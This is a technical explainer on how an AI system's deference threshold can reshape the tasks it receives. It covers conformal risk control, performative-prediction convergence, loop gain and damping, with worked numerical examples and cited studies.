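# Feedback loops in which deference thresholds reshape the inputs an AI system receives

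## What loop does a deference threshold create?

An AI system that works alongside people usually needs a rule for when to hand a task to a human. Under a common rule, the system scores its own uncertainty, acts if the score is below a cutoff, and defers if it is above. The deference threshold, λ, is the setting that fixes the cutoff, and a higher λ means the system defers more often. Researchers have built such rules for programs that read chest X-rays, agents that operate a phone for its owner, and robot arms that can ask an expert for the next movement.

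The operator of such a system picks λ using past tasks with known answers. This works only if future tasks resemble the past ones, but the threshold itself can make them differ. People notice how often a system asks for help and may change what they give it. The operator then picks a new λ using the newer tasks, and the new λ can change the tasks again.

### Choosing λ from labelled tasks

The usual tools come from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn a model's rough confidence scores into guarantees that hold however good or bad the model is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The operator sets aside labelled tasks that the model never saw in training, called the calibration data. Each task gets a score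 that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The operator then uses a quantile of these scores as a cutoff. With 1,000 calibration tasks and an accepted error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 901st smallest score. For a new task, the system puts every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff into a prediction set. The probability that the set contains the true answer, called its coverage, is then at least 90%, but the sets are large if the model is poor.

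If the new task is drawn from the same pile as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of 1,001 positions among the old scores, and the true answer is in the set for 901 of those positions.

The simplest way to turn a prediction set into a decision about whether to defer is to let the system act when the set holds exactly one answer and ask a human otherwise. The system can then act wrongly only when the true answer is outside the set, so it acts wrongly on at most 10% of tasks.

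Conformal risk control skips the sets and works with losses directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require a loss that has an upper bound B and never rises when λ rises. For deferral the natural loss is 1 if the system acts and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or defers. So B = 1, and the second condition holds task by task, because more deference can turn a 1 into a 0 and never the reverse. The operator fixes an error limit α, the highest acceptable average loss, and takes the smallest λ for which

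(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on the i-th calibration task. The extra B stands in for the future task, at its worst possible value, since nobody has seen its loss yet. With α = 0.10 and n = 1,000, the calibration data may contain at most 99 wrong answers that the system acted on. Taking the smallest such λ matters because handing over everything would satisfy any limit. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which calibrates agents that use search and other tools, dismisses that policy as safe and useless.

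The proof compares the real operator with one who can also see the future task's loss and chooses λ from all n + 1 losses. The future task is a random pick from the n + 1 tasks, so its expected loss at that λ is the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α. The real operator assumes the worst about the missing loss and so chooses a λ at least as high, which cannot increase the loss.

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, with a separate threshold for each finding and a limit of 5%. When the base classifier answered every case, it was wrong about infiltration 21.9% of the time. With the threshold, the system acted on a wrong answer in 3.5% of cases. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the error rate was already 3.8%, and the method did not change it. Averaged over findings, the system still handled about 91% of cases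 alone. However, the calibration and test images came from the same collection, so they were bound to resemble each other.

Both methods assume this resemblance, which is formally called exchangeability. *MultiRisk* (2025) explains it informally as the calibration tasks and the future task being equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are the standard case. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. For a 90% target and 1,000 calibration tasks, Angelopoulos and Bates find that actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. An operator should therefore expect to miss the target by a point or two by chance, and a change in the inputs can cause a much larger miss.

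### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose a system answers easy tasks wrongly 5% of the time and hard ones 45% of the time, and a share h of its tasks is hard. Suppose also that it defers the same share λ of both kinds. This is a simplification, since a useful uncertainty score would pick out the hard tasks first, but it keeps the arithmetic to one line. With deferred tasks counting as no loss, the risk, meaning the average loss, is

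risk = (1 − λ)(0.05 + 0.4h).

At h = 0.2 a system that never deferred would have a risk of 0.13. To meet a limit of 0.10 the operator needs 1 − λ = 0.10/0.13, so λ = 0.231. (The finite-sample correction for 1,000 calibration tasks would push this to about 0.238. The example leaves it out.)

Out of 1,000 tasks, humans now get 231 and the system answers 769, of which it gets 100 wrong. The limit applies to all 1,000 tasks, and the error rate among those the system answers itself is still 13%. It is easy to confuse the rate over all tasks with the rate among those the system answers. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), which presents a safeguard for phone agents, describes a 1% limit as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions do harm, but the loss it calibrates averages over all proposed actions, including those the agent holds back.

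If h rises to 0.5 and λ stays the same, the risk becomes 0.769 × 0.25 = 0.192, nearly twice the limit. Counting deferrals would not detect the increase, since humans still receive 231 of every 1,000 tasks. Returning the risk to 0.10 would require λ = 0.6.

A system at the opposite extreme from this simplification, deferring only hard tasks, also breaks its limit when h rises from 0.2 to 0.5. At h = 0.2, it meets the limit by deferring a third of the hard tasks. If it still defers a third at h = 0.5, its risk is 0.175, somewhat better than 0.192. Reviewers would at least notice the extra work, because they would get 167 tasks per 1,000 instead of 67.

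### How the loop closes

So far h has moved for no stated reason. There is a loop once h depends on λ:

1. The operator deploys a threshold, say λ = 0.231.
2. Users and surroundings respond. Users who see the system ask for help in doubtful cases may trust it with harder work, or they may stop sending it easy work that it keeps handing back.
3. The system receives a different mix of tasks, say h = 0.5 where it used to be 0.2.
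4. These tasks, once they have labels, become the new calibration data.
5. The operator recalibrates, gets λ = 0.6 and deploys it to the same users, who respond again.

Users may respond differently the second time. At λ = 0.6 the system defers on most of its work, so users may start taking hard tasks straight to a human. The threshold would then be far too cautious for the tasks that remain. A threshold is stable if recalibrating on the inputs it produces would leave it unchanged, and the operator cannot tell from one turn of the loop whether the process is heading towards a stable threshold.

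Step 2 is the empirical one. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians reacted when an AI aid explicitly withheld its prediction, rather than behaving as if there were no AI, and that those new to AI did worse as a result. So people do respond to deferral, but the experiment tested how they diagnosed a patient already in front of them, not which patients they would refer next.

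A robot's deference threshold can change the inputs it receives even if people don't change their behavior in response. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate a robot arm that either acts or asks an expert at each step. Changing the threshold changes the arm's path, so they rerun every calibration task under every candidate threshold.

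### Where the change comes from, and what changes

Inputs also shift for reasons unrelated to λ. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives hospital examples of both kinds of shift. An ageing population changes the patients regardless of the hospital's software, while a triage system may itself alter which patients arrive. Most of the shifts that Feng and colleagues plan for, such as new apps, operating systems and languages, are external. After an external shift, the operator can recalibrate once and keep that threshold until the next one. If the threshold caused the shift, recalibrating it can shift the inputs again.

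Real systems get both kinds of input at once, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data at any moment as a mixture in which a share 1 − w responds to the deployed model and a share w changes independently of it. If half the tasks in the example come from users who respond, with h = 0.5, and half come from a steady stream with h = 0.2, the overall share of hard tasks is 0.35 and the risk at λ = 0.231 is 0.146.

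It also matters whether the correct answers change along with the inputs. In the example, only the mix of tasks changed, and a hard task was as likely to go wrong afterwards as before. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a disease classifier calibrated on scans that were half from infants and half from adults, then used where only 5% of patients are infants. In the loop above, the new inputs depend on the operator's calibration data, which makes it feedback covariate shift.

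Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with a model that predicts hospital readmission. A high-risk prediction triggers follow-up care, which prevents the readmission, so patients with the same features now have a different outcome. In the example, such a change might leave h at 0.2 but raise the error rate on hard tasks from 45% to 60%. The risk at the old λ would then be 0.123, and the operator could not detect this by reweighting the old labelled tasks.

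Splitting tasks into only easy and hard can hide covariate shift within a category. If users begin to send more difficult hard tasks, the 45% rises even though the correct answer to each task hasn't changed.

### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the standard notation for systems that change their own data. Their distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, replace the model with a threshold λ and write D(λ). In the running example, D(λ) reduces to a single function h(λ), the share of hard tasks that arrive while λ is in force.

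With the map one can write down what ordinary calibration gets wrong. Let

R(λ, λ′) = (1 − λ′)(0.05 + 0.4h(λ))

be the risk of applying threshold λ′ to the inputs that λ produced. An operator who is running λ has data from D(λ), and chooses λ′ so that R(λ, λ′) is within the limit. After the switch, the risk that counts is R(λ′, λ′).

Suppose the system began with no deference, with h(0) = 0.2, and that h(0.231) = 0.5. Then R(0, 0.231) = 0.10, as calibrated, but R(0.231, 0.231) = 0.192, which is higher than the initial R(0, 0) = 0.13. The operator introduced deference to reduce errors and ended up with more of them. A higher λ does lower the risk on any fixed set of tasks, but here the users' response more than offset that reduction. Conformal risk control relies on a loss that never rises with λ, and this condition can hold for every task yet fail for the risk the operator actually experiences.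 *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) therefore asks for coverage under the distribution that a stable predictor itself brings about.

The map is an idealisation. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that it is stateless, meaning that the same model always leads to the same distribution. But users remember, and someone who saw the system fail may keep hard tasks away from it long after the operator has changed the threshold back. The operator also rarely knows the map in advance, and each deployment reveals it at only one value of λ.

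### Labels for every task

The analysis of the loop assumes that every task, deferred or not, eventually gets a correct label. Without those labels, retraining can fail in a different way. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies decision-makers such as lenders, who learn about repayment only for the loans they grant. It constructs a case in which a model retrained only on accepted applicants ends up at the opposite end of its parameter range from the right answer, even though the population never reacts to the model. Deference reverses which cases lack labels. The human's answers label the deferred tasks, while the tasks the system handled alone may never have been checked. To satisfy the assumption, someone has to check those too, which uses up the human time the threshold was meant to save.

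Counting a deferred task as no loss is a similar convention. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, objects that a deferral rate doesn't measure how the deferred cases turn out, and it evaluates the system and its reviewers together. If reviewers got 5% of the deferred tasks wrong, then at λ = 0.6 and h = 0.5 they would add 0.03 to the risk, bringing it to 0.13, above the limit of 0.10.

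## How does the threshold change the tasks and states the agent meets?

A deference threshold can change an agent's inputs in three ways. Users may send different tasks. If the agent acts alone more often, it ends up in different situations partway through a task. The people who handle deferred cases also see a different mix, which can change how accurately they answer and therefore the labels used in the next calibration.

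Researchers have directly measured how a threshold changes the reviewers' mix of cases. Its effect on the situations an agent gets into is well understood, though mostly from work on imitation rather than thresholds. The evidence on routing, meaning users' choice of which tasks to send, comes only from related behaviour. None of the studies discussed below varies a deference threshold and then records what people send next.

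### What users send next

Which tasks users withdraw matters more than how many. In the running example, 200 of every 1,000 tasks are hard, and at λ = 0.231 the risk is 0.10. If users tire of deferrals and withdraw half of each kind, the mix and the risk stay the same. If they withdraw half of the easy tasks only, a third of the remaining tasks are hard and the risk rises to 0.141. If they withdraw half of the hard tasks only, the risk falls to 0.073. So if a study measures only how much people use a system, an operator can't tell from it which way the threshold will need to move.

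The most controlled evidence on how people react when a system declines comes from Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions with an AI system's responses, which included zero, two or four refusals depending on the group, with or without a short reason. On a five-point satisfaction scale, a bare refusal scored about 1.2. Even wrong answers scored higher, although participants rated them less accurate than correct ones. Giving a reason raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no reliable difference when there were four. Yet, at least over a session of about 17 minutes, the groups did not differ in their overall evaluation of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again.

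The experiment also bears on the idea that people who see a system hold back in doubtful cases will trust it with harder ones. Participants rated a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate in its answers than one that never did. But they had no reason to rate it higher, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions instead of attaching them to the hard ones, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A threshold that works makes the remaining answers more accurate, and users might notice that over time. The researchers also chose the questions, so participants could not decide which ones to give the system.

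In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages exchanged between 36 undergraduates and ChatGPT from December 2022 to January 2024. After weeks in which ChatGPT more often stated its limitations, such as having no access to current events, students used it less. But a separate analysis of how long each student kept using ChatGPT found that those who saw more stated limitations tended to continue for longer. Both findings could be true, since a student might cut back for a week without quitting. However, the second analysis fitted 23 predictors to only 36 people, and heavy users would encounter more stated limitations anyway. Neither analysis separated easy tasks from hard ones.

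The same logs show that users can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the task, which usage counts don't capture. One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question in its own voice, and it declined because it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline.

Users often reword a request when a conversation runs into trouble. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, examined 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from two weeks in April and May 2026. About half contained some friction, a broad category that includes misunderstandings, wrong answers and rounds of clarification. Of the conversations with friction, users repaired the problem directly in half, for instance by pasting in missing material, and reworded the request in 22%. The data cover single conversations, so they do not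 show who stopped using Claude or what users asked in later conversations.

Adding missing material may make a task easier for the system, while rewording alone may only give the task another chance to pass the threshold. Suppose users reword and resubmit all 231 deferred tasks in the running example, and each resubmission works as an independent second try. The system now acts on 178 of them and gets 23 wrong, in addition to the original 100 errors. Errors now affect 123 of the 1,000 original tasks, or 12.3%, which is well above the limit. But an operator who counts every submission separately would see 123 errors among 1,231 inputs, which is still 10%. If users resubmitted only 22% of the deferred tasks, the total would be 105 errors.

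Users of coding agents can also change how often the agent stops to ask. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and notes that users can disable all the prompts. These prompts are not an uncertainty threshold, but if users could switch off deferrals the same way, they would set λ to zero for their own tasks, whatever value the operator had calibrated.

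Field data show how common the lighter forms of this are. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. However, this compares people at different stages, and those who disliked working with the agent had probably left long before their 750th session.

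In the same data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, probably because hard tasks prompt questions. This correlation doesn't show whether asking questions then leads users to give the agent fewer hard tasks or more of them. To find out, someone would have to change how often the agent asks while keeping the users comparable.

Judging by what people say they mind, users may lose more trust in a system that asks too little than in one that asks too much. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 reports of agent failures from Reddit. Needless requests for permission or input made up 1.2% of them, and consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2%. These shares are poor estimates of how often the failures happen, because they did not track what 73 experienced users reported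 in a follow-up survey. But the survey participants who rated needless asking considered it mild, at 1.9 on a five-point scale of seriousness. Participants said they would be less willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control than after other failures. These findings concern stated intentions, often about situations the participants had only read about.

An experiment on routing would need to let people choose whether to delegate. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) provides a suitable interface, in which users can either carry out an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, so researchers can observe the delegation. If researchers randomly assigned thresholds to users and sorted the tasks by difficulty, they could estimate h(λ), the share of hard tasks at each threshold.

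### Situations the agent reaches by acting

An agent's actions affect what it faces next. If the robot arm described earlier asks an expert when unsure, it continues from wherever the expert leaves it. If it acts on its own, it may knock over a cup and have to continue from there. Logs from a cautious arm will contain few knocked-over cups. Other actors can also change what an agent faces, as when simulated drivers react to a more cautious planner.

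Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell gave the classic analysis in a 2011 paper on programs that learn to act by imitating an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. One mistake can take the program into a situation the expert never encountered. It has no relevant training there, so it may err at every remaining step. The expected number of errors can then grow with T²ε rather than Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, a program that always recovers makes one error on average, while one that errs at every step after its first mistake makes about 37.

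An operator who lowers λ runs the same risk. Suppose an expert took over at every doubtful step while the logs were recorded, and the agent would err on 1% of the logged steps if it acted on all of them. Replaying a 100-step task from these logs without deference predicts one error, because the expert's interventions kept earlier mistakes from affecting later steps. If the agent cannot recover from a slip, it would actually make about 37 errors on average, and the other 36 would occur in situations that are missing from the logs.

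Whether a lower but nonzero λ leads to those errors depends on the uncertainty score. If the score rises in unfamiliar situations, the agent asks for help soon after the slip, and the operator sees more requests than expected from the logs. If the agent is confident and wrong, it continues without asking for help.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the program act, has the expert label the situations it reaches, adds these to the training data, and retrains the program. After enough rounds, errors grow only in proportion to T, provided that single mistakes are recoverable. In a racing game, a program trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it was given, while DAgger produced one that stayed on after 15 rounds. The experiment changed who was in control rather than a threshold, but the same lesson applies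 to thresholds. We can't tell from old logs how an agent will do once it has more freedom, and someone has to label the situations it then gets into.

Later work added thresholds to this process. In ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, a robot hands control to a human when a situation looks too novel or too risky. The method sets these thresholds using situations the robot has already visited, so that the human steps in about as often as planned. But new thresholds change which situations the robot meets next, so the data used to set them are always slightly out of date.

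Liu and colleagues avoid this by rerunning their robot arm's calibration tasks for each threshold. This requires tasks that can be reset and repeated, and a company can't do that with last month's customer interactions.

### The people who answer the deferred cases

Lowering λ gives reviewers fewer cases and a different mix of them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Too Much of the Same*, using three deferral methods on chest X-rays. The rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. At thresholds that sent about 10% of all images to a human, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the images in the rarer class. If incoming images had the same class balance as the training images, the rarer class would make up roughly 12% to 16% of the reviewer's cases, compared with about 3% for a reviewer who saw every image. The imbalance between the two classes' deferral rates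 grew as the methods deferred less.

In this case deferral makes the reviewer's queue more balanced than the full stream. It can also make the queue less balanced, when a class is rare in the training data but common in use. As the researchers removed more photographs of one class of galaxy from the training data, that class's share of the deferred photographs rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third.

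To test how an unbalanced queue affects people, they asked 226 online participants to sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. All the images came from cases that one of the methods had deferred. Some participants saw an even split, while for others 90% of the images belonged to one class. Participants were less accurate on whichever class was more common. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when 90% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when 10% were.

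This result is the opposite of what the prevalence effect in visual search would lead one to expect. Under that effect, people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage or a tumour on a mammogram, miss it more often than they would if it were common. The researchers instead suspect a test-taker effect, in which students who have ticked "A" several times in a row start to doubt that the next answer can also be "A". In the lopsided queues, the longer a participant's run of identical answers, the more likely the eventual switch was to be wrong. This pattern did not appear in the even queue.

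This explanation rests on an exploratory analysis of laypeople who received no feedback. A radiologist, who expects most scans to be normal, may react differently. The experimenters also set the mix themselves, so the claim that a threshold changes reviewers' accuracy is an inference from separate measurements of the threshold's effect on the mix and the mix's effect on people.

If the effect is real, it can distort calibration, because the reviewers' answers are often the only labels for the deferred cases. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the system would have been right on 87% of the deferred cases, and the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the reviewers are 90% accurate, the system appears to be wrong 20% of the time. If their accuracy drops to 80%, that figure rises to 28%. The operator would then raise λ, even though the system's true error rate on these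 cases was still 13%. The assumption that every task eventually gets a correct label rules this out, but it holds only if someone also checks the reviewers.

People's accuracy also changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A threshold could add to such changes by increasing workload, since raising λ from 0.231 to 0.6 sends reviewers 600 cases per 1,000 instead of 231. If reviewers tire with each case, more deference makes them less reliable, but this is a conjecture. Accuracy stayed flat over all 150 images in the galaxy experiment, and the simulated experts in Mou and colleagues' experiments get better or worse with time, regardless of the cases they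 receive.

Their system uses the time and the expert's recent record to decide whether to defer. On an image classification task, the human and model together were 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than with a system that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern over a session, and withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

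However, the system gets this feedback only on cases it defers. If it defers very little after an expert performs badly for a while, it can't detect when the expert recovers, and it may go on deferring too little. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending the expert a case to check.

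## When does repeated recalibration settle, oscillate or run away?

Whether repeated recalibration settles depends on how strongly users respond to the threshold and how far each recalibration then moves it in response to them. Researchers have mostly studied this question for whole models retrained on new data, under the name "performative prediction". Much of what they found also applies to a threshold, although a single threshold is easier to handle than a model with many parameters.

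### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable models from optimal ones. Deploying a stable model produces data on which no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on those data gives back the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the forecaster announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, so a confident forecast partly fulfils itself. Take μ = ε = 0.2. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0 and refits after each large batch of flips moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and ends up at 0.25, where the announced and true probabilities are both 75%. This forecast is stable, with an average squared error of 0.1875.

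But announcing 83.3% would make the true probability 76.7% and reduce the error to 0.1833. This forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Refitting never arrives at this forecast, because the best forecast for any fixed batch of flips is the observed frequency.

The optimal deference threshold λ is the lowest one that meets the error limit on the tasks the system receives when that threshold is in use. Repeated recalibration can at best reach a stable threshold, which may not be the optimal one.

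### Why retraining settles when the response is weak

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues concerns repeated risk minimisation. The operator trains the model with the lowest loss on the current data, deploys it, collects new data and starts again. The theorem uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift. If the parameters of two models differ by one unit, their data distributions differ by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
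- The smoothness, β, limits how much such a shift matters for training. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
- The strong convexity, here written c, measures how sharply the loss curves. For every unit the parameters move, the slope changes by at least c.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < c/β, or equivalently if ρ = εβ/c is below 1.

The proof compares two deployed models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given parameter value the average slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Retraining finds the point where the slope is zero. Since the slope changes by at least c per unit, a difference of βεd in the slope can move that point by at most βεd/c, which is ρd. So each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the two models by at most ρ. If one of them is the stable model,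 retraining leaves it unchanged and moves the other closer to it.

The value of ρ also determines how long settling takes. In the worst case the theorem allows, reducing the initial error a thousandfold takes 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99. An operator who retrained monthly at ρ = 0.9 would wait more than five years. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case that converges no faster than this, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Mahrous and Di Pietro ask how reliable prediction sets are once a system has stabilised, which may take many rounds when ρ is close to 1.

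Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose a parameter θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is the outcome times θ, which has no curvature. If the outcome is even slightly positive, the best parameter is −1, and if it is even slightly negative, the best parameter is 1. Now suppose the outcome equals ε times the deployed θ, where ε is positive. Deploying 1 makes the outcome positive, so retraining gives −1. That makes the outcome negative, so retraining gives 1 again. The parameter alternates between the two values forever, however small ε is.

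The theorem does not cover a deference threshold as it stands. The loss from a wrong action is 0 or 1, which lacks the required curvature, and the operator looks for the lowest λ that meets a limit instead of minimising the loss. But, as in the theorem, it matters how far the inputs move when the deployed setting changes and how far the newly chosen setting moves when the inputs change.

A change in the mix of tasks can disturb a deference threshold more easily than it can a flexible model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses models flexible enough to fit every kind of input separately. If hard tasks become more common, such a model's best prediction for each one stays the same, so a change in the mix alone does not disturb retraining. The loop continues only if the model also changes the outcomes. A deference threshold is a single number that has to suit the whole mix,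 so the share of hard tasks can drive the loop even if each hard task is as hard as before.

### The loop gain of a threshold

Let T(λ) be the threshold that recalibration would choose from the tasks that arrive while λ is in force. In the running example, with an error limit of 0.10,

T(λ) = 1 − 0.10 / (0.05 + 0.4h(λ)),

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. At a stable threshold λ*, T(λ*) = λ*.

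The loop gain, g, is the slope of T at λ*. It measures how far the newly required threshold moves per unit change in the deployed one. If the deployed threshold is off by a small amount e, the next one is off by about ge and the one after by about g²e. When g is between −1 and 1, the error dies out. If g is negative, the error changes sign each round, so the threshold is alternately too high and too low. If g is below −1, these swings grow. If g is above 1, the threshold moves further from λ* on the same side each round, until it reaches another stable threshold or the end of its range.

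So a threshold can be stable and still repel every threshold near it.

In the running example the gain has a simple form:

g = 4(1 − λ*)² × h′,

where h′ is the change in the share of hard tasks per unit change in λ. The factor 4(1 − λ*)² is the amount by which recalibration raises the threshold for each unit increase in h. If users withdraw hard tasks as deference rises, h′ is negative and so is g. If they withdraw easy tasks, or trust a more cautious system with harder ones, both are positive. The ρ of the convergence theorem is an upper bound on the size of the response and ignores its sign, but the sign decides whether an operator can repair the loop by moving more slowly.

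### Users who withdraw hard tasks

As an invented example, suppose 60% of users' tasks are hard when the system never defers, and users take hard tasks elsewhere as it defers more. The share of hard tasks is h = 0.6 − 0.5λ, where λ is the threshold. The operator starts at λ = 0 and recalibrates every round. The threshold overshoots to 0.655, drops to 0.371, rises to 0.537 and settles near 0.483, where 36% of tasks are hard and the loop gain is −0.53.

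Now suppose users react three times as strongly, with h = 1.2 − 1.5λ, kept between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 every task is hard and the risk is 0.45, so recalibration sets the threshold to 0.778. At that threshold only about 3% of tasks are hard and the realised risk is 0.014. From these data, the operator concludes that no deference is needed and sets the next threshold to 0. The threshold alternates between 0 and 0.778 for as long as the operator keeps recalibrating.

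| Round | λ, weak response | Realised risk | λ, strong response | Realised risk | λ, strong response, damped | Realised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.290 | 0 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.055 | 0.778 | 0.014 | 0.389 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 0.371 | 0.136 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.526 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.537 | 0.085 | 0.778 | 0.014 | 0.530 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.453 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.529 | 0.100 |

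The operator expects a risk of 0.10 or less after every recalibration. Under the weak response, the realised risk exceeds 0.10 in every second round, but by less each time. Under the strong response, it averages 0.232, more than twice the limit, if each round has the same number of tasks.

The strong response has a stable threshold at 0.529, but its loop gain is −1.33. An operator who started at 0.55 would get successive thresholds of 0.5, 0.565, 0.476 and 0.591, with each swing about a third larger than the last. By the eleventh recalibration, the threshold would be back at 0. A gain below −1 produces these growing swings only through further recalibration, so an operator who set λ to 0.529 and left it there would keep the risk at 0.10, provided nothing else changed.

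Inputs that don't depend on the threshold make the loop more stable. Lee and Zrnic prove that if a share w of the data ignores the deployed model, the factor that multiplies the error each round is scaled by 1 − w. Suppose half the tasks come from the strongly reacting users and the other half from a steady stream with 20% hard tasks. The stable threshold then falls to 0.470 and the gain becomes −0.84, so recalibration settles on its own, though it takes many rounds.

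An operator can estimate the gain from the thresholds. Hardt shows that when the response is linear, the ratio of two successive updates gives the strength of the feedback, which is enough to calculate the stable point. Under the weak response, the first update was +0.655 and the second −0.284, a ratio of −0.43. This gives a stable threshold of 0.655/1.43, or 0.457, which is closer to the true value of 0.483 than either of the two recalibrated thresholds. The method fails if the users' response changes over time. It is also far off under the strong response, where λ keeps hitting 0, and gives 0.389 instead of 0.529.

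### Moving only part of the way

Damping means moving only a fraction γ of the way from the current threshold to the newly computed one:

next λ = (1 − γ)λ + γT(λ).

Damping the updates leaves the stable thresholds where they were, since the operator still stops moving exactly when T(λ) = λ. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − γ(1 − g) instead of g. For the strong response and γ = 0.5, this factor is 1 − 0.5 × 2.33 = −0.16, and the threshold settles near 0.529 within three or four rounds. The risk is still 0.181 after the first recalibration, because the operator has moved only halfway to the threshold computed from the data. At least one conformal motion planner damps its updates in this way.

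| Loop gain g | Full updates | Damped updates |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Threshold moves away on one side | Still moves away, more slowly |
| Between 0 and 1 | Settles from one side | Settles more slowly |
| Between −1 and 0 | Settles with shrinking swings | Settles, often faster |
| Below −1 | Swings grow | Settles if γ is below 2/(1 − g) |

Damping also reduces jitter. Each recalibration uses a finite sample, so each new threshold contains some chance error, part of which carries over to later rounds. At g = −0.95, the threshold would vary about 3.2 times as widely as a single calibration does. For the strong response with γ = 0.5, it would vary only half as widely.

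Calibrating on older data as well has a similar effect. Khorsandi and colleagues trained models on equal parts of the last two rounds' data. In a setting that measures sensitivity differently from Perdomo and colleagues, this raised the limit for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. On a public credit dataset with simulated reactions from applicants, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused, especially in early rounds. Adding more rounds helped less and less. In the threshold example, pooling two rounds makes recalibration settle for any g between −2 and 1. This range includes the strong response, though settling takes longer than with damping. Old data also delay the reaction to changes that the threshold did not cause, such as a new product.

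An operator who doesn't know how much damping to apply can use a cruder method, bisection. The operator first deploys λ = 0.5 and checks whether recalibration would increase or decrease deference. If it would increase deference, the next threshold is 0.75, otherwise 0.25, and each later step halves the interval again. For the strong response, the fifth threshold tried is 0.531. The method always finds a stable threshold if the mix of tasks changes gradually with λ, whatever the gain.

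For models with many parameters, retraining fails above ρ = 1 because the problem itself is hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when ρ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody expects an efficient algorithm. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly. An operator with one threshold avoids this difficulty, but one with a separate threshold for each of many kinds of task may not.

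### When the gain is above 1

If g is above 1, damping can slow the runaway but can't stop it, because the multiplier, 1 + γ(g − 1), is above 1 for every positive γ.

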